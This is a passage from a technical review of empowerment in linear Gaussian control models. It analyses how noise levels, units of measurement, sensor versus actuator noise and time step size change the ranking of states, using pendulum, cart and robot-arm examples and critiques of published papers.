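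The assumed noise is large. With the angle in radians, a variance of 1 means a standard deviation of 57 degrees for the angle and 57 degrees per second for the velocity, which is too much for a practical sensor. The simulated controller knew the pendulum's state exactly, and the noise was used only to calculate empowerment.

A more realistic noise level would change the ranking on these maps. For a pendulum with g/l = 1 per second squared (a rod nearly 10 metres long), the printed matrix with Δt = 0.7 and P = 0.1 gives an empowerment of 0.75 bits upright and 0.32 bits hanging under unit noise. If the noise instead has a standard deviation of 1 degree for the angle and 1 degree per second for the velocity, empowerment is 8.96 bits upright and 9.23 bits hanging.

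### Whether a strong motor explains the ridge

Salge and colleagues noticed that the ridge appeared at roughly the power at which the pendulum can reach the top without swinging back and forth. They suspected that the inversion might reflect a real change in the machine. An agent with a weak motor benefits from being upright, where gravity helps it reach other states, while an agent with a strong motor can reach everything from the bottom and doesn't need to climb.

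The calculation does not support this reading, because the matrix T describes only small departures from the path without pushes, and its entries do not change when the motor becomes strong enough to lift the weight. Power and noise affect the capacity only through their ratio, P/N, so the same ridge would form with a weak motor and less noise. In a real pendulum, a strong motor may well make the hanging position as good as any other, but showing this would require a calculation that follows large pushes through the full motion.

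In their discussion, Salge and colleagues also suggest that the linear approximation gets worse at high power, which is surely true of their pendulum. With g/l = 1, Δt = 0.7 and a budget of 1, the pushes give the final angle a standard deviation of more than a radian, and over that range gravity's pull is far from proportional to the displacement. They checked the matrix against a fit to 625 simulated push sequences, with five strengths at each of the four steps, and the two maps were very similar. But they ran this check at P = 0.1, so it supports the approximation at low power and doesn't test it at the budgets that produced the ridge.

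The failure of the linear approximation makes the high-power maps unreliable, but it does not explain why the ranking reverses. The ranking of states A and B reverses in a system that is exactly linear, and reducing the noise changes the pendulum's map in the same way as increasing the power, even though the pushes are no larger.

### The effect of the time step on the gains

Another error in the matrix does affect the order of the two rest positions. The matrix moves the pendulum forward in jumps of Δt and treats its speed and the pull of gravity as constant during each jump. In a real pendulum without friction, a small patch of states, measured as angle times velocity, keeps the same area as it moves. One jump instead multiplies the area by 1 − (g/l)Δt² cos φ. For g/l = 1 and Δt = 0.7, this factor is 0.51 at the top and 1.49 at the bottom. The product of the gains measures the area of the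 outcomes, so the matrix makes this product too small at the top and, relative to the top, too large at the bottom.

The size of the error is easy to calculate for a pendulum at rest, because the equations for small departures from either rest position have exact solutions. The following values are for four pushes of 0.7 seconds each, in the units of the printed matrix:

| | Gains, hanging | Product | Gains, upright | Product |
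|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps of 0.7 s | 5.65 and 2.37 | 13.4 | 18.24 and 0.50 | 9.1 |
| Exact motion | 2.17 and 1.67 | 3.6 | 92.5 and 0.29 | 27.3 |

With the jumps, the upright position has the larger top gain and the hanging position has the larger product, so the upright position scores higher below P/N = 6.2 and the hanging position scores higher above it. This ratio is just beyond the highest budget on the published maps, which fits the survey's remark that the upright position has a high value on all of them. With the exact motion, the upright position has both the larger top gain and the larger product, so it scores higher at every ratio, for any rod length and time step. This is because gravity amplifies every push near the top and counteracts it near the bottom.

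The ridge depends on how the hanging position compares with its neighbours, such as a pendulum at rest 0.5 radians (29 degrees) to one side. With the printed matrix and g/l = 1, the tilted position has higher empowerment when P/N is below 0.92, and the hanging position has higher empowerment above that. The difference is only about 0.002 bits at both P/N = 0.5 and P/N = 1.5, but a controller that compares exact numbers will still act on it. With the exact motion over the same 2.8 seconds, the hanging position has the smallest product of gains of any state, so it has the lowest empowerment on the map at high P/N.

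At least for this rod, the ridge comes from the coarse time step, and P/N determines only whether it is visible. A shorter rod swings faster, and once the horizon exceeds half its swing period, the argument about neighbouring states no longer applies, so a ridge could still appear for other reasons. States A and B are safer evidence that the ratio alone can reverse a ranking.

### Consequences for later work

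Later researchers often treat the upright position's high empowerment as known. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) uses it as an intuitive example: an underpowered pendulum can controllably reach fewer states from the bottom than from the top. The exact gains for the two rest positions agree with this.

Zhao and colleagues say the "essential property" of empowerment is that an agent maximising it comes to rest at an unstable balance point, and they judge methods of estimating empowerment partly by whether the upright pendulum gets a high value. They compare the estimates with the three-step version of the pendulum matrix. At every time step, that matrix has the larger top gain in the upright position and the larger product in the hanging position, so with a high enough P/N their standard would also rank the hanging position first. A low estimate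 for the upright position may therefore be due to either the estimator or the assumed ratio.

Other papers keep P small so that the linear approximation holds. Tiomkin and colleagues restrict their theory to weak control signals because they consider the interesting problems to be those an agent cannot solve by force. They connect empowerment with a system's sensitivity to small pushes, which determines the ranking of states when P/N is low.

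In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe essentially the 2012 paper's method as the standard one, and consider its linear approximation reasonable when actions are small enough. Their own version linearises around the action sequence the controller is considering, so the system no longer has to stay close to the path it would follow without pushes. With this version, a simulated one-legged hopper got up after a fall and settled in a crouch. The researchers were surprised that crouching scored higher than standing straight.

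Chung and colleagues interpret the capacity as the volume of final states that the agent can achieve. This is accurate when P/N is high, because the product of the gains then ranks states with the same number of controllable directions. When P/N is low, the capacity reflects the largest gain, and a long, thin set of outcomes can have a higher capacity than a round one with a greater volume. Which case applies depends on the ratio, not on whether the actions and noise are small. A budget of 0.01 with a noise standard deviation of 0.01 gives P/N = 100, and state B ranks above state A. Raising the noise standard deviation to 0.1 gives P/N = 1, and state A ranks above state B.

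## Units of measurement and the shape of the noise

The example in which states A and B swapped order assumed that the robot's two readings were equally noisy. Most machines combine sensors of different quality, and often of different kinds. If a cart measures its position in metres and its speed in metres per second, it is not obvious what it would mean for the two errors to be equal. The modeller has to choose the size of the noise in each reading and decide whether the errors are related. The covariance matrix K contains these choices, with the noise variance of each reading on the diagonal and the covariances between errors elsewhere.

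### Whitening

Water-filling requires equal and independent noise in all readings, because rotating unequal noise would make the errors in the separate channels depend on each other. Salge and colleagues avoid this by dividing each reading by the standard deviation of its noise. If that standard deviation is 0.5 metres for position and 2 metres per second for speed, the position row of T doubles, the speed row halves, and both readings then have noise of variance 1. Dividing a reading by a known number loses no information, so the capacity stays the same.

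For correlated noise, the survey first rotates the readings into directions in which the errors are independent, and then does the same division. In matrix form, this amounts to multiplying the readings by K^(-1/2), the matrix whose square is the inverse of K:

K^(-1/2) S = K^(-1/2) T A + W,

where W has variance 1 in every direction. Engineers call this step whitening. The modeller replaces T with K^(-1/2) T and solves the problem as before.

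Correlation alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a shaking camera watches the robot's hand, and its errors in the two coordinates tend to have the same sign. Each error still has a variance of 1, but with a correlation of 0.8 the variance is 1.8 along one diagonal of the table and 0.2 along the other. State A can only move the hand along the noisy diagonal, so its gain falls from 4 to 2.22. State B can move the hand in any direction, and its gains change from 1 and 1 to 0.56 and 5. With a budget of 1, the values are:

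| Correlation of the errors | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 2.20 bits | 1.29 bits |
| 0 | 1.16 bits | 0.58 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.84 bits | 1.29 bits |

If the correlation is above 0.6, state B has both the larger top gain and the larger product, so it scores higher at every budget.

### The covariance as a ruler

After whitening, the distance between two outcomes is measured in noise standard deviations, so the survey describes noise as a kind of "distance measure" for how hard two actions are to tell apart. For the cart, K determines how large a difference in position counts as much as a given difference in speed. The ratio of the two differences has units of time. If the noise has a standard deviation of one metre in position and one metre per second in speed, that ratio is one second, and two carts a metre apart differ as much as two carts whose speeds differ by a metre per second.

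Suppose the cart's actions change only its position in state C, by 2 metres (root mean square), and only its speed in state D, by 3 metres per second. With noise of variance one, the signal-to-noise ratio is 4 in state C and 9 in state D. If another programmer stores position in decimetres, leaves speed in metres per second, and again assumes noise of variance one, the same change in position is 20 units and the ratio for state C becomes 400.

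| Position noise | Speed noise | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1 metre per second | 1.16 bits | 1.66 bits |
| 1 decimetre | 1 metre per second | 4.32 bits | 1.66 bits |

State C overtakes state D although the cart is the same. The two tie when the position noise is 67 centimetres.

If the programmer had used decimetres for speed as well, the exchange rate would have remained one second and state D would have stayed ahead, with 4.91 bits to 4.32. But unit noise would have become a tenth as large in both readings, multiplying P/N by 100, which is enough to reverse the order of states A and B.

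### What a change of units leaves alone

As with the one-metre rail, mutual information does not depend on units if one converts the noise too. *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) gives a short proof for smooth, invertible changes of variables. Such a change multiplies the joint density and the product of the separate densities by the same factors, which cancel because mutual information depends on the ratio of the two. *Beyond Normal* (2023) extends the proof to every continuous one-to-one map.

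In decimetres, the cart's movement becomes 20 units and its one-metre noise becomes 10 units, so state C still scores 1.16 bits. The programmer who got 4.32 bits converted the movement but kept the noise at one unit, which in effect gave the cart a position sensor ten times as precise.

*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023), which studies agents that learn varied skills without rewards, treats the invariance as a drawback. An agent that maximises the mutual information between its skills and the resulting states has no reason to travel far, because short movements work as well as long ones if they are distinguishable. Fixed sensor noise does give an agent a reason to travel, because doubling a movement without doubling the noise raises the signal-to-noise ratio, whereas a change of units scales both equally.

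The formula in Chung and colleagues' paper does depend on units, even when the noise is converted. It gives empowerment as half the natural logarithm of the determinant of the final state's covariance, without subtracting the matching noise term. Switching from metres to centimetres therefore adds ln 100, or about 4.6, for each position coordinate. If the noise is the same everywhere, every state gains the same amount and the controller behaves as before, but the result is no longer an amount of information.

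The choice of units matters less when P/N is high. Whitening divides the product of the gains by the determinant of K. If K is the same in every state, and the actions can move the readings in every direction from each state, all the states gain or lose the same number of bits and their order does not change. States C and D do not meet this condition because the actions in each control only one of the two readings, so the relative scale of the readings matters for them at any P/N.

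### The pendulum's exchange rate

Salge and colleagues call their assumption of unit noise "without loss of generality". This is correct if the modeller also transforms T, but in their pendulum experiment they derive T from the equations of motion and use its singular values without transforming it. Some of their maps show the angle in degrees, but T must be in radians, because the derivative of the sine is the cosine only in radians. Unit noise therefore means one radian (57 degrees) in angle and one radian per second in speed, so the exchange rate between them is again one second.

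The following values are for the printed four-step matrix, with the same settings as before (g/l = 1, Δt = 0.7 and P = 0.1).

| Angle noise | Speed noise | Upright | Hanging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57° | 57° per second | 0.75 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 1° | 57° per second | 5.72 bits | 5.41 bits |
| 57° | 1° per second | 5.86 bits | 4.84 bits |
| 1° | 1° per second | 8.96 bits | 9.23 bits |

The upright position still scores higher if only the angle sensor or only the speed sensor is improved, but the hanging position scores higher if both are. A programmer who converted T to degrees and again assumed unit noise would get the last row. But with the exact motion, the upright position scores higher in all four cases.

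Tiomkin and colleagues also use radians, radians per second and standard Gaussian noise for their pendulum, and they note that the observation noise sets the resolution. They apply the same unit-noise formula to a pole on a moving cart, which also requires a common scale for the cart's position and the pole's angle. If position is in metres, a metre of travel counts as much as a radian of lean, whatever the pole's length. But leaning by a radian moves the tip of a one-metre pole through a metre and the tip of a ten-centimetre pole through only ten centimetres.

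### Precise but unimportant sensors

Empowerment is infinite if the actions affect even one noiseless direction, because whitening divides that direction's gain by zero. The survey therefore requires every singular value of K to be greater than zero. A zero singular value can be hard to notice. For example, if two sensors share exactly the same error, each looks noisy, but the difference between their readings has no noise.

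A very small noise variance causes a similar problem while the value is still finite. Suppose a cart has one motor, and the only reading is its position, with one metre of noise. In the open, its actions move it by 2 metres and it scores 1.16 bits. Against a wall that blocks it in both directions, it scores zero. Now add an ammeter that measures the motor current. The commands change the current by 1 ampere, and the ammeter's noise is 0.01 amperes, so this reading alone has a signal-to-noise ratio of 10,000. When one action affects several readings with independent noise, their ratios add:

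- in the open, ½ log₂(1 + 4 + 10,000) = 6.6442 bits
- against the wall, ½ log₂(1 + 10,000) = 6.6439 bits

The ammeter feeds the command back to the cart whether or not the cart moves. The ammeter raises both scores and makes them nearly equal, so even a small computational error could now send the cart to the wall. An exact ammeter would make both scores infinite.

Adding a sensor can never lower the true capacity, since the agent could ignore it. But if a modeller includes every available sensor at its real precision, the most precise ones dominate, even if they matter little. The modeller can instead leave out precise but unimportant sensors, or assume more noise than they have. K then reflects both how accurate the sensors are and how much the modeller cares about each reading.

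According to the survey, K can also come from a learned model such as a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts outcomes together with their uncertainty and so supplies a covariance directly. That covariance includes uncertainty due to limited data as well as real randomness, so a state can have low estimated empowerment merely because the agent has rarely visited it. The survey gives no method for separating the two sources of uncertainty.

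### The units of the actions

A power budget shared by several actions has the same problem with units. The usual budget limits the average of a₁² + a₂² + …, which gives one unit of each action the same weight. This sum is consistent for the pendulum, because its successive pushes are all of the same kind. But a robot may have a drive motor that takes commands in newtons and an arm joint that takes them in newton-metres, so the sum would add squared newtons to squared newton-metres.

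Suppose the robot has a single reading. In state E, only the drive affects it, by one noise standard deviation per newton. In state F, only the arm does, by two standard deviations per newton-metre. With a budget of 1, state E scores 0.50 bits and state F scores 1.16. If the programmer switches the torque to newton-centimetres and again sets the budget to 1, state F's score falls to 0.0003 bits, because the largest allowed root-mean-square torque has dropped from one newton-metre to one newton-centimetre.

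The remedy is again to convert the assumption along with the units. If the budget limits the average of aᵀRa, where the matrix R gives the cost of each action and combination of actions, one replaces T with TR^(-1/2). With both corrections, the matrix for water-filling is

K^(-1/2) T R^(-1/2).

Raising the budget does not always stop the action units from affecting how states rank. If there are as many actions as readings, and all the directions are controllable, changing R multiplies the product of the gains by the same factor in every state. But with more actions than readings, changing R can favour one state over another at any budget. For example, states E and F have two actions and one reading, and which of them ranks higher depends on the units however large P becomes.

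### Learned coordinates

When a neural network learns the coordinates, the readings and actions have no physical units. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, train networks to compress each camera image into 1,024 numbers and each action sequence into 32. The networks also learn a matrix that predicts the later image's numbers from those of the action sequence. Water-filling then gives the capacity, with unit noise and a fixed power budget in the learned coordinates.

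The network could halve the image numbers and the decoder, which reconstructs the image, could double them again. The reconstruction would be just as good, but every gain would fall to a quarter. Halving the action numbers would instead multiply every gain by four. Training also favours smaller image numbers, because they reduce the prediction error in the learned coordinates. The 2019 method therefore penalises any departure from an average squared value of one, for both images and actions, to keep empowerment values comparable between training runs and environments. This fixes the overall scale but not the relative scale of the coordinates, so the pendulum's angle may take up more of the available range in one run and its speed more in another.

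The 2020 version of the method is trained only on reconstruction and prediction errors, neither of which fixes the scale. Zhao and colleagues compare normalised maps there, and divide the spread between runs by the average because the methods' outputs are on different scales. Normalisation removes a constant factor, but doubling the coordinates multiplies the capacity by a constant only when the signal-to-noise ratio is very low. At higher ratios, doubling them changes the shape of the map, and normalisation does not undo any reversal caused by the scale.

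## Noise in sensors, in actuators and in the dynamics

The covariance matrix K describes the randomness in the final reading but not its source. A camera may blur the position of a robot's hand, a motor may deliver slightly more or less force than commanded, or a gust of wind may push the arm while it moves. Sensor noise is added after the dynamics have acted, so an unstable state does not amplify it. Actuator noise passes through the dynamics with the action, so whatever amplifies the action also amplifies the noise.

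The survey by Salge and colleagues uses a single term, Z, for combined acting and sensing noise. A modeller who gives Z the same variance in every state is in effect treating all the noise as sensor noise.

### A ball on a hill and a ball in a bowl

The simplest system that separates the two is

x(t+1) = λx(t) + a(t) + w(t).

For example, x could be the distance of a ball from its resting point. Each step multiplies this distance by λ, then adds a push a(t) and a random disturbance w(t) with variance N_w. λ is greater than 1 if the ball is on top of a hill, where it rolls away from the resting point, and between 0 and 1 if it is in a bowl of syrup, where it sinks back toward it. The disturbance enters at the same point as the push, so it is actuator noise. After n steps, a sensor measures x with an error v of variance N_v.

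By the time of the reading, the last push has its original size, the push before it has grown or shrunk by a factor of λ, and the one before that by λ². The gain is the sum of the squares of these factors:

g = 1 + λ² + … + λ^(2(n−1)).

If P limits the total over all n pushes, the agent does best by making each push proportional to its effect on the reading, and all in the same direction. This gives the reading a variance of gP. The disturbances are independent of one another, and together they contribute gN_w. The capacity is therefore

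C = ½ log₂(1 + gP/(gN_w + N_v)) = ½ log₂(1 + P/(N_w + N_v/g)).

In the second form, a larger gain reduces the effect of the sensor noise and leaves the effect of the actuator noise unchanged. With three steps and a budget of 1, the gain is 21 for λ = 2 and 1.3125 for λ = 0.5, and the values are:

| Noise | Hill (λ = 2) | Bowl (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor only, N_v = 1 | 2.23 bits | 0.60 bits |
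| Actuator only, N_w = 1 | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Both, N_v = N_w = 1 | 0.48 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Both, but N_w = 0.1 in the bowl | 0.48 bits | 0.56 bits |

With sensor noise alone, the hill scores far higher than the bowl. With actuator noise alone, g cancels and every λ gives the same value, so empowerment gives a controller no basis for choosing the hill over the bowl. With both kinds of noise, the hill still scores higher if the noise levels are the same at the hill and the bowl, but its value cannot exceed ½ log₂(1 + P/N_w), or 0.50 bits here, however unstable it is.

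In the last row the ranking reverses, because the disturbances are weaker in the bowl. The bowl scores higher whenever the variance of its actuator noise is below 0.29. This holds for any budget P, because with a single reading the state with the smaller N_w + N_v/g always scores higher.

### Several readings

With several actions and readings, suppose every action has independent actuator noise of variance N_w and every reading has independent sensor noise of variance N_v. The directions of the singular value decomposition still separate the channel, and the floor of the water-filling vessel under direction i is now at height N_w + N_v/gᵢ. Actuator noise raises the floor equally in every direction, so it reduces empowerment without changing how the agent should divide its budget.

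Without sensor noise the floor is flat. The k controllable directions get equal shares, and

C = (k/2) log₂(1 + P/(kN_w)).

The formula no longer includes the sizes of the gains, only the number of controllable directions. This reverses the ranking of the robot arm's state A, with gains of 4 and 0, and state B, with gains of 1 and 1. At a budget of 1 and unit sensor noise, empowerment was 1.16 bits in state A and 0.58 in state B. With unit actuator noise instead, it is 0.50 bits in state A and 0.58 in state B, and state B stays ahead at every budget. If the arm has both unit actuator noise and sensor noise, state A leads at this budget only when the sensor noise variance is above 0.28.

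The pendulum with four pushes has two controllable directions in every state, so under actuator noise alone its empowerment would be the same everywhere. A controller could not use empowerment to find the upright position, regardless of the time step or the accuracy of the matrix.

Process noise can enter at a different point from the action. Suppose a cart has two gears, and a unit of command moves it 2 units in high gear and 1 in low. If the command is noisy, each gear amplifies the noise as much as the command, so with P = N_w = 1 empowerment is 0.50 bits in either gear. Wind, however, moves the cart equally far in both gears. If it shifts the cart by a random distance of variance 1, empowerment is 1.16 bits in high gear and 0.50 in low, the same as with unit sensor noise. To compare two states, a modeller therefore needs to know how strongly each one amplifies the disturbance as well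 as the action.

### Noise that differs between states

When Daubt and Redder drop the noise term, they assume equal noise in every state. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) studies a case where that assumption is clearly false, because the agent shares its world with another agent whose movements it cannot predict.

Their simulated world was a flat plane with two discs, each 0.15 metres in radius. At every time step, an action turned the first disc by up to 45 degrees either way, and the disc then accelerated in the direction it faced. The discs bounced off each other elastically. The second disc moved at random in one version, went straight ahead in another and stayed fixed in a third. From each starting position, the researchers simulated all 625 sequences of four turns, with five possible angles per turn, and ran each sequence ten times. They recorded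 the two components each of the first disc's final position and velocity, and computed the covariances between these four values and the four turns.

These covariances determine both T and the noise. T comes from the best linear prediction of the readings from the turns, and the covariance of the noise is what this prediction fails to explain:

K = K_ss − K_sa K_aa⁻¹ K_as,

where K_ss contains the covariances among the readings, K_aa those among the turns, and the other two blocks those between turns and readings. The formula in the paper has the blocks for turns and readings exchanged, which may be only a misprint.

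Empowerment was the same wherever the discs could not meet. Where some action sequences led to a collision and others avoided it, empowerment fell substantially if the second disc moved at random, and much less if it was predictable or fixed. When the first disc chose its turns by empowerment, it ran into the predictable disc from most starting positions but into the random one on only three of its paths, although nobody had programmed it to avoid collisions. Contact could also raise empowerment, which was high when the discs overlapped at the start, because the elastic force was about to throw them apart and the first disc could partly choose the direction.

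With a predictable or fixed second disc, nothing in this simulation is random. Ten runs of the same sequence end in exactly the same state, so empowerment should be infinite. It came out finite because the final position does not depend strictly linearly on a turn, and the method counts every departure from the straight-line fit as noise. The value for open space therefore depends on how curved the relation is over turns of up to 45 degrees. Part of the small drop near a fixed disc may come from fitting a straight line poorly to a bounce. The larger drop near the random disc is better evidence that randomness lowers empowerment, since the bounces follow the same rule there and the main difference is real randomness.

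The noise that a second agent adds to the first agent's model depends on how well that model predicts the second agent, even if the second agent does not act randomly. If the first agent learned the second's habits, it would have less noise in its model and more empowerment near the second agent.

### Noise that grows with the command

The noise can also depend on the action. The survey's linear model excludes this by assuming that Z is independent of A. But a motor that is accurate to within 10% makes larger errors when it pushes harder, and many researchers believe the same of muscles. *Modeling Inter-trial Variability of Saccade Trajectories* (2016) adopts Harris and Wolpert's model for eye movements. In that model, the noise in the control signal has power proportional to the square of the signal, and the mechanics of the eye then filter the noise.

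The evidence from animals is mixed. *Optimal Control of Saccades by Spatial-Temporal Activity Patterns* (2012) called the experimental support for this assumption still limited. In *Posture dependent factors influence movement variability when reaching to nearby virtual objects* (2022), people's peak speed in reaching for the same target differed with their starting posture, but the overall scatter of their movements did not differ accordingly. This suggests that part of the noise does not depend on the command. *Neural structure of a sensory decoder for motor control* (2022) found that the relation between the mean and variance of monkeys' eye movements changed with the size of the target they followed.

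For empowerment, the difference between constant and proportional noise is large. Suppose a robot can command any position from 0 up to the end of a rail, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.1 near zero that rises to about 10% of the command further out, or 0.1√(1 + a²) for a command a. The small-noise formula, with the Fisher length now measured in units of the local noise, gives the capacity:

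| Length of the rail | Constant noise of 0.1 | Proportional noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 4.6 bits | 2.9 bits |
| 100 units | 7.9 bits | 3.7 bits |
| 1,000 units | 11.2 bits | 4.2 bits |

With constant noise, making a rail ten times as long always adds 3.3 bits of empowerment. With proportional noise, it adds less than one bit, and less each time, because distinguishable positions lie further and further apart. The choice of noise model can also reverse a ranking. With constant noise, a 1,000-unit rail has 11.2 bits and a 10-by-10-unit tabletop has 9.2. If the noise on each axis is proportional to the command for that axis, the tabletop has 5.7 bits and the rail has 4.2.

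Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, describe an extreme form of this slow growth in radio channels. When the gain changes too fast for anyone to predict, capacity grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Their own subject is a different measure from empowerment. They ask how fast a controller can reduce its uncertainty about a system by steering it to a known point, when a random factor B multiplies every command. If B has mean m and variance s², and the aim is to keep the average squared distance from the target bounded, their general formula reduces to

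½ log₂(1 + m²/s²).

A motor whose effect varies by 10% has a control capacity of 3.33 bits, so it can stabilise a system that multiplies every deviation by up to about 10 at each step. Additive sensor noise and process noise do not affect whether Ranade and Sahai's controller can stabilise the system. They keep the system from settling exactly on the target, but when it is far from the target they are negligible compared with the random variation in the motor's effect. In the linear Gaussian model, by contrast, additive noise determines every value of empowerment.

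### Partially observed systems in continuous time

In *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby derive empowerment for linear systems without dividing time into steps. Their model has process noise in the dynamics and noise in the sensor. Both are Gaussian and also white, which means that the noise at each moment is independent of the noise at every other. The budget P limits the total squared control signal over the horizon T.

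The derivation centers on the controllability Gramian, a matrix that adds up how pushes at every earlier moment affect the final state. For a system with one state variable, it is the continuous version of the gain g. A similar matrix adds up the process noise. The directions of the noise matrix need not match those of the controls, so the researchers use iterative water-filling to find the best division of the budget.

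Several results depend on the type of noise. One is that capacity falls to zero as the horizon T becomes very long, which assumes that the variance of the sensor noise grows in proportion to T. This assumption suits a sensor that accumulates errors, such as a wheel counter that estimates distance travelled. A camera that takes one picture at the end has the same error however long the robot has been moving, and with such a sensor the capacity of a stable system approaches a positive limit. Even with accumulating errors, capacity does not fall to zero in a system that is unstable in every direction, because the effect of an early push grows exponentially and soon exceeds the accumulated error.

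For a perfect sensor, they prove that capacity stays finite over an infinite horizon, both in stable systems and in systems unstable in every direction. The proof for the unstable case rescales the effects of the control and the noise by the same growing factor, which then cancels. This cancellation is why every λ gave the same value. With one state variable and noise that enters with the control, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/N) at every horizon, where N is the strength of the process noise.

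The same cancellation explains a result that seems odd at first. The researchers made a system return to rest faster and faster after each push, and its empowerment did not fall to zero. It approached about 1.98 bits, whatever the duration of the control. A system that forgets a push almost immediately might seem impossible to influence, but it also forgets the disturbances, so the little that remains of the push is no harder to detect. With fixed sensor noise the result disappears. The following values are for one state variable with a time constant τ (the time in which a deviation shrinks to 37%), a long horizon, and a budget and noise strength of 1:

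| Time constant | Process noise only | Fixed sensor noise only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.50 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.50 bits | 0.035 bits |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.50 bits | 0.004 bits |

The paper reports that capacity is proportional to the horizon T when T is very short. This is correct if the agent has a fixed amount of power, but the paper assumes a fixed total budget, which allows stronger pushes over a shorter horizon. In the system with one state variable and a perfect sensor, the stronger pushes exactly offset the shorter time, so the capacity stays the same.

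### The near-past window

The researchers also simulated three damped systems with time constants of 3, 1.3 and 0.6 seconds, over horizons of up to 10 seconds. Empowerment peaked at a shorter horizon in the systems with shorter time constants. They conclude that only a limited window of recent control contributes to empowerment, and that the dynamics therefore suggest a natural horizon, which modellers otherwise have to choose themselves.

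For the ball in the bowl, with λ = 0.5, the last three pushes account for 98% of the gain that an endless series of pushes would have, so earlier pushes hardly matter. This holds for both sensor and actuator noise because it depends on the relative effects of the pushes. In unstable systems, such as the ball on the hill, the earliest pushes have the most influence. With λ = 2 and ten pushes, the first accounts for 75% of the gain and the last three for less than 0.01%.

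### Lyapunov exponents

Tiomkin and colleagues connect empowerment with the Lyapunov exponent, a standard measure of instability. The exponent is the average rate at which two nearby paths of a system separate, expressed as the logarithm of the growth factor. The researchers generalise empowerment by varying how long the agent acts, how long it then waits, and how much of the later path it observes. In ordinary empowerment, the agent acts throughout and observes only the final state. If it instead acts once, waits for a long time and then observes the final state, the logarithms of the gains per step approach what the researchers call control Lyapunov exponents. These measure how fast paths separate in the directions that the agent can push.

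In the one-variable system, a single push followed by n − 1 steps has a gain of λ^(2(n−1)). With sensor noise alone and λ greater than 1, the capacity after many steps is approximately

C ≈ (n − 1) log₂ λ + ½ log₂(P/N_v).

Each further step adds log₂ λ bits, which is the Lyapunov exponent in base 2. For λ = 2 and unit noise, a push yields 9.0 bits of empowerment after ten steps and one more bit with each later step.

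Process noise at every step stops this growth. If it has variance N_w and the sensor is perfect, the signal-to-noise ratio approaches (P/N_w)(1 − 1/λ²). For λ = 2 and P = N_w = 1, the capacity settles at 0.40 bits. More unstable systems still have higher capacities, but with these values of P and N_w they all stay below 0.50 bits. If noise enters only with the push itself, the capacity is 0.50 bits regardless of λ.

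The published theory includes both types of noise in its equation for the sensor reading, but its capacity formula contains only the response to the actions and noise of variance 1. Its values are therefore for sensor noise alone. A controller using this formula swung up a pendulum of 1 kilogram and 1 metre with a torque of at most 1 newton-metre, about a tenth of what would hold it horizontal. The swing-up took about 13 seconds with ordinary empowerment and about 10 with the version based on Lyapunov exponents. The same method also balanced a double pendulum and a pole on a cart.

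Tiomkin and colleagues explained why sensor noise matters in an earlier version of the paper, from December 2022. In their pendulum, process noise enters with the torque and "undergoes the same gain sequence as the control signal". They concluded that sensor noise is essential for comparing states. The passage is missing from the 2024 publication, although the link between empowerment and instability depends on this point.

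### The time step

A simulation divides time into steps of length Δt, and the modeller has to decide what happens to the noise and the budget when the steps become shorter. Take a cart whose speed equals the command plus actuator noise, so that its position simply adds up both. Over a horizon H there are H/Δt steps. If the average squared command at each step may be up to P, the best strategy is to choose one command at random and hold it, which gives the final position a variance of H²P. If the noise has variance N at each step and is independent from step to step, its contributions partly cancel, and their total variance is only HNΔt. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

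HP/(NΔt).

It grows without limit as the step shrinks. A programmer who refines the simulation and leaves N unchanged removes the noise without intending to.

Reinforcement learning researchers know this effect from agents that explore by acting at random. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) notes that if the agent picks a new random action at every very short time step, the randomness averages out. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) gives an example in which an agent moves left or right at unit speed for two seconds and earns a reward if it ends at least one unit from where it started. If it chooses a direction at random at each step, it succeeds 62% of the time when the two seconds are divided into four steps, 4% with twenty, and less than once in a million attempts with a hundred.

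The remedy is to increase N as the steps become shorter. If N = q/Δt, with q constant, the ratio is HP/q at every step length. The random displacement in one step then has a variance of qΔt. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) uses this scaling because the disturbances then converge to Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. The white process noise in the 2017 theory already scales this way.

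The budget can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the cart has only sensor noise, of variance N_v, and P limits the sum of the squared commands over all steps. Twice as many steps then leave half as much for each, and the ratio becomes HPΔt/N_v, which falls to zero. The following values are for a horizon of one second, with P and all noise variances equal to 1:

| Time step | Actuator noise, fixed power at each step | Sensor noise, fixed total budget |
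|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1.73 bits | 0.069 bits |
| 0.01 seconds | 3.33 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 0.001 seconds | 4.98 bits | 0.0007 bits |

In the other two combinations, the ratio does not depend on the step length. With sensor noise and fixed power at each step, it is H²P/N_v. With actuator noise of fixed variance and a fixed total budget, it is P/N, because the two errors cancel. Correcting only the noise in that last case, by setting N = q/Δt, makes the capacity fall to zero as the step shrinks. If the budget also changes, to a limit on the squared command integrated over time, the result is the same at every step length.

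Tiomkin and colleagues report that their empowerment values for the pendulum converge as the time step Δt shrinks. Their published equations multiply each action by Δt, so a fixed cap on the sum of the squared actions would drive every value to zero. The 2022 version omits this factor, and the same cap would let the values grow without bound. For the values to converge to a positive, finite limit, the cap must apply to the integral of the squared torque, which is consistent with their remark that P has the units of energy.

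Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose rating machines by their empowerment per joule. They consider such comparisons meaningful only if everyone states the noise model, the horizon and how energy use is counted. A variance given "per step" is hard to interpret unless the step length is stated too.

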